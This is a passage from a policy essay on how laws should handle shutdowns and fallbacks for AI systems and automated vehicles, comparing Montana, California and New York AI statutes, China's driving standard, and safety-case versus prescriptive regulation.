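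The clause recognised that a shutdown can cause harm, but it was weak because a developer could have considered the risk and still built a shutdown that cut off every customer at once. The developer may also not know that a power company depends on its model, let alone what happens there when the model stops responding. The power company knows more about this and is better placed to prepare a backup.

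Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy, taking account of recognised frameworks. An earlier draft appears to have also required deployers to be able to return control to people, to consider disruption from a shutdown, and to test a plan for operating without the AI. The enacted duty is more general, though a sensible policy would cover these things anyway.

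The best-known state laws on advanced AI models do not seem to impose a comparable duty either. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. A developer might discuss harm from a shutdown in the documents it produces under these laws, but neither law appears to require it.

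### Should the law choose the fallback?

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) write that rules for automated vehicles must give companies enough legal certainty without overregulating them. Prescribing the fallback gives more certainty because companies know what to build, inspectors know what to test, and other drivers learn what to expect.

A prescription can also rule out a simple but poor fallback. Under China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, a car that relies on a fallback user must be able to change lanes during its fallback manoeuvre if that person does not take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. From July 2027, manufacturers can no longer introduce a new type of such car that can only stop in its lane.

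But no single action is safe in every situation. A rule that cars must clear the lane after a collision would have favoured the pull-over that injured the pedestrian in the Cruise accident. Lawmakers could add exceptions, but the car would have to recognise each one, and the list would probably grow after every accident. Prescribing a fallback can also discourage a company from using a better one.

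Requiring a safety case makes the manufacturer explain when its fallback works and when it doesn't. It also leaves room for new designs. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who administer vehicle laws in North America, supported the UN draft's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones. The weakness is that the company writes the argument, chooses much of the evidence and profits from approval. An authority with few engineers may be unable to find a flaw in a long, confidently written document. The proposed UN guidance also makes safety cases harder to compare. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it doesn't presume that any one way of applying the careful-driver standard is better than another.

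A law can instead let the company choose the fallback but specify the evidence it must provide, much as F3269 does. Companies would have to state the conditions in which the fallback works, the time it needs, what harm it can do and how they tested it. Regulators could require stronger evidence where failure would be worse, as IEC 61508 does through its bands for rarely used safety functions. They could also keep a few fixed minimums, such as the Chinese lane-change rule, where experience shows that companies would otherwise choose something worse.

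This approach suits AI agents particularly well, because a refund, a database rollback and a handover at a pumping station differ too much for a legislature to prescribe one fallback for all of them. Regulators would still need to hire people who can judge the evidence, which may be harder than writing the rule.
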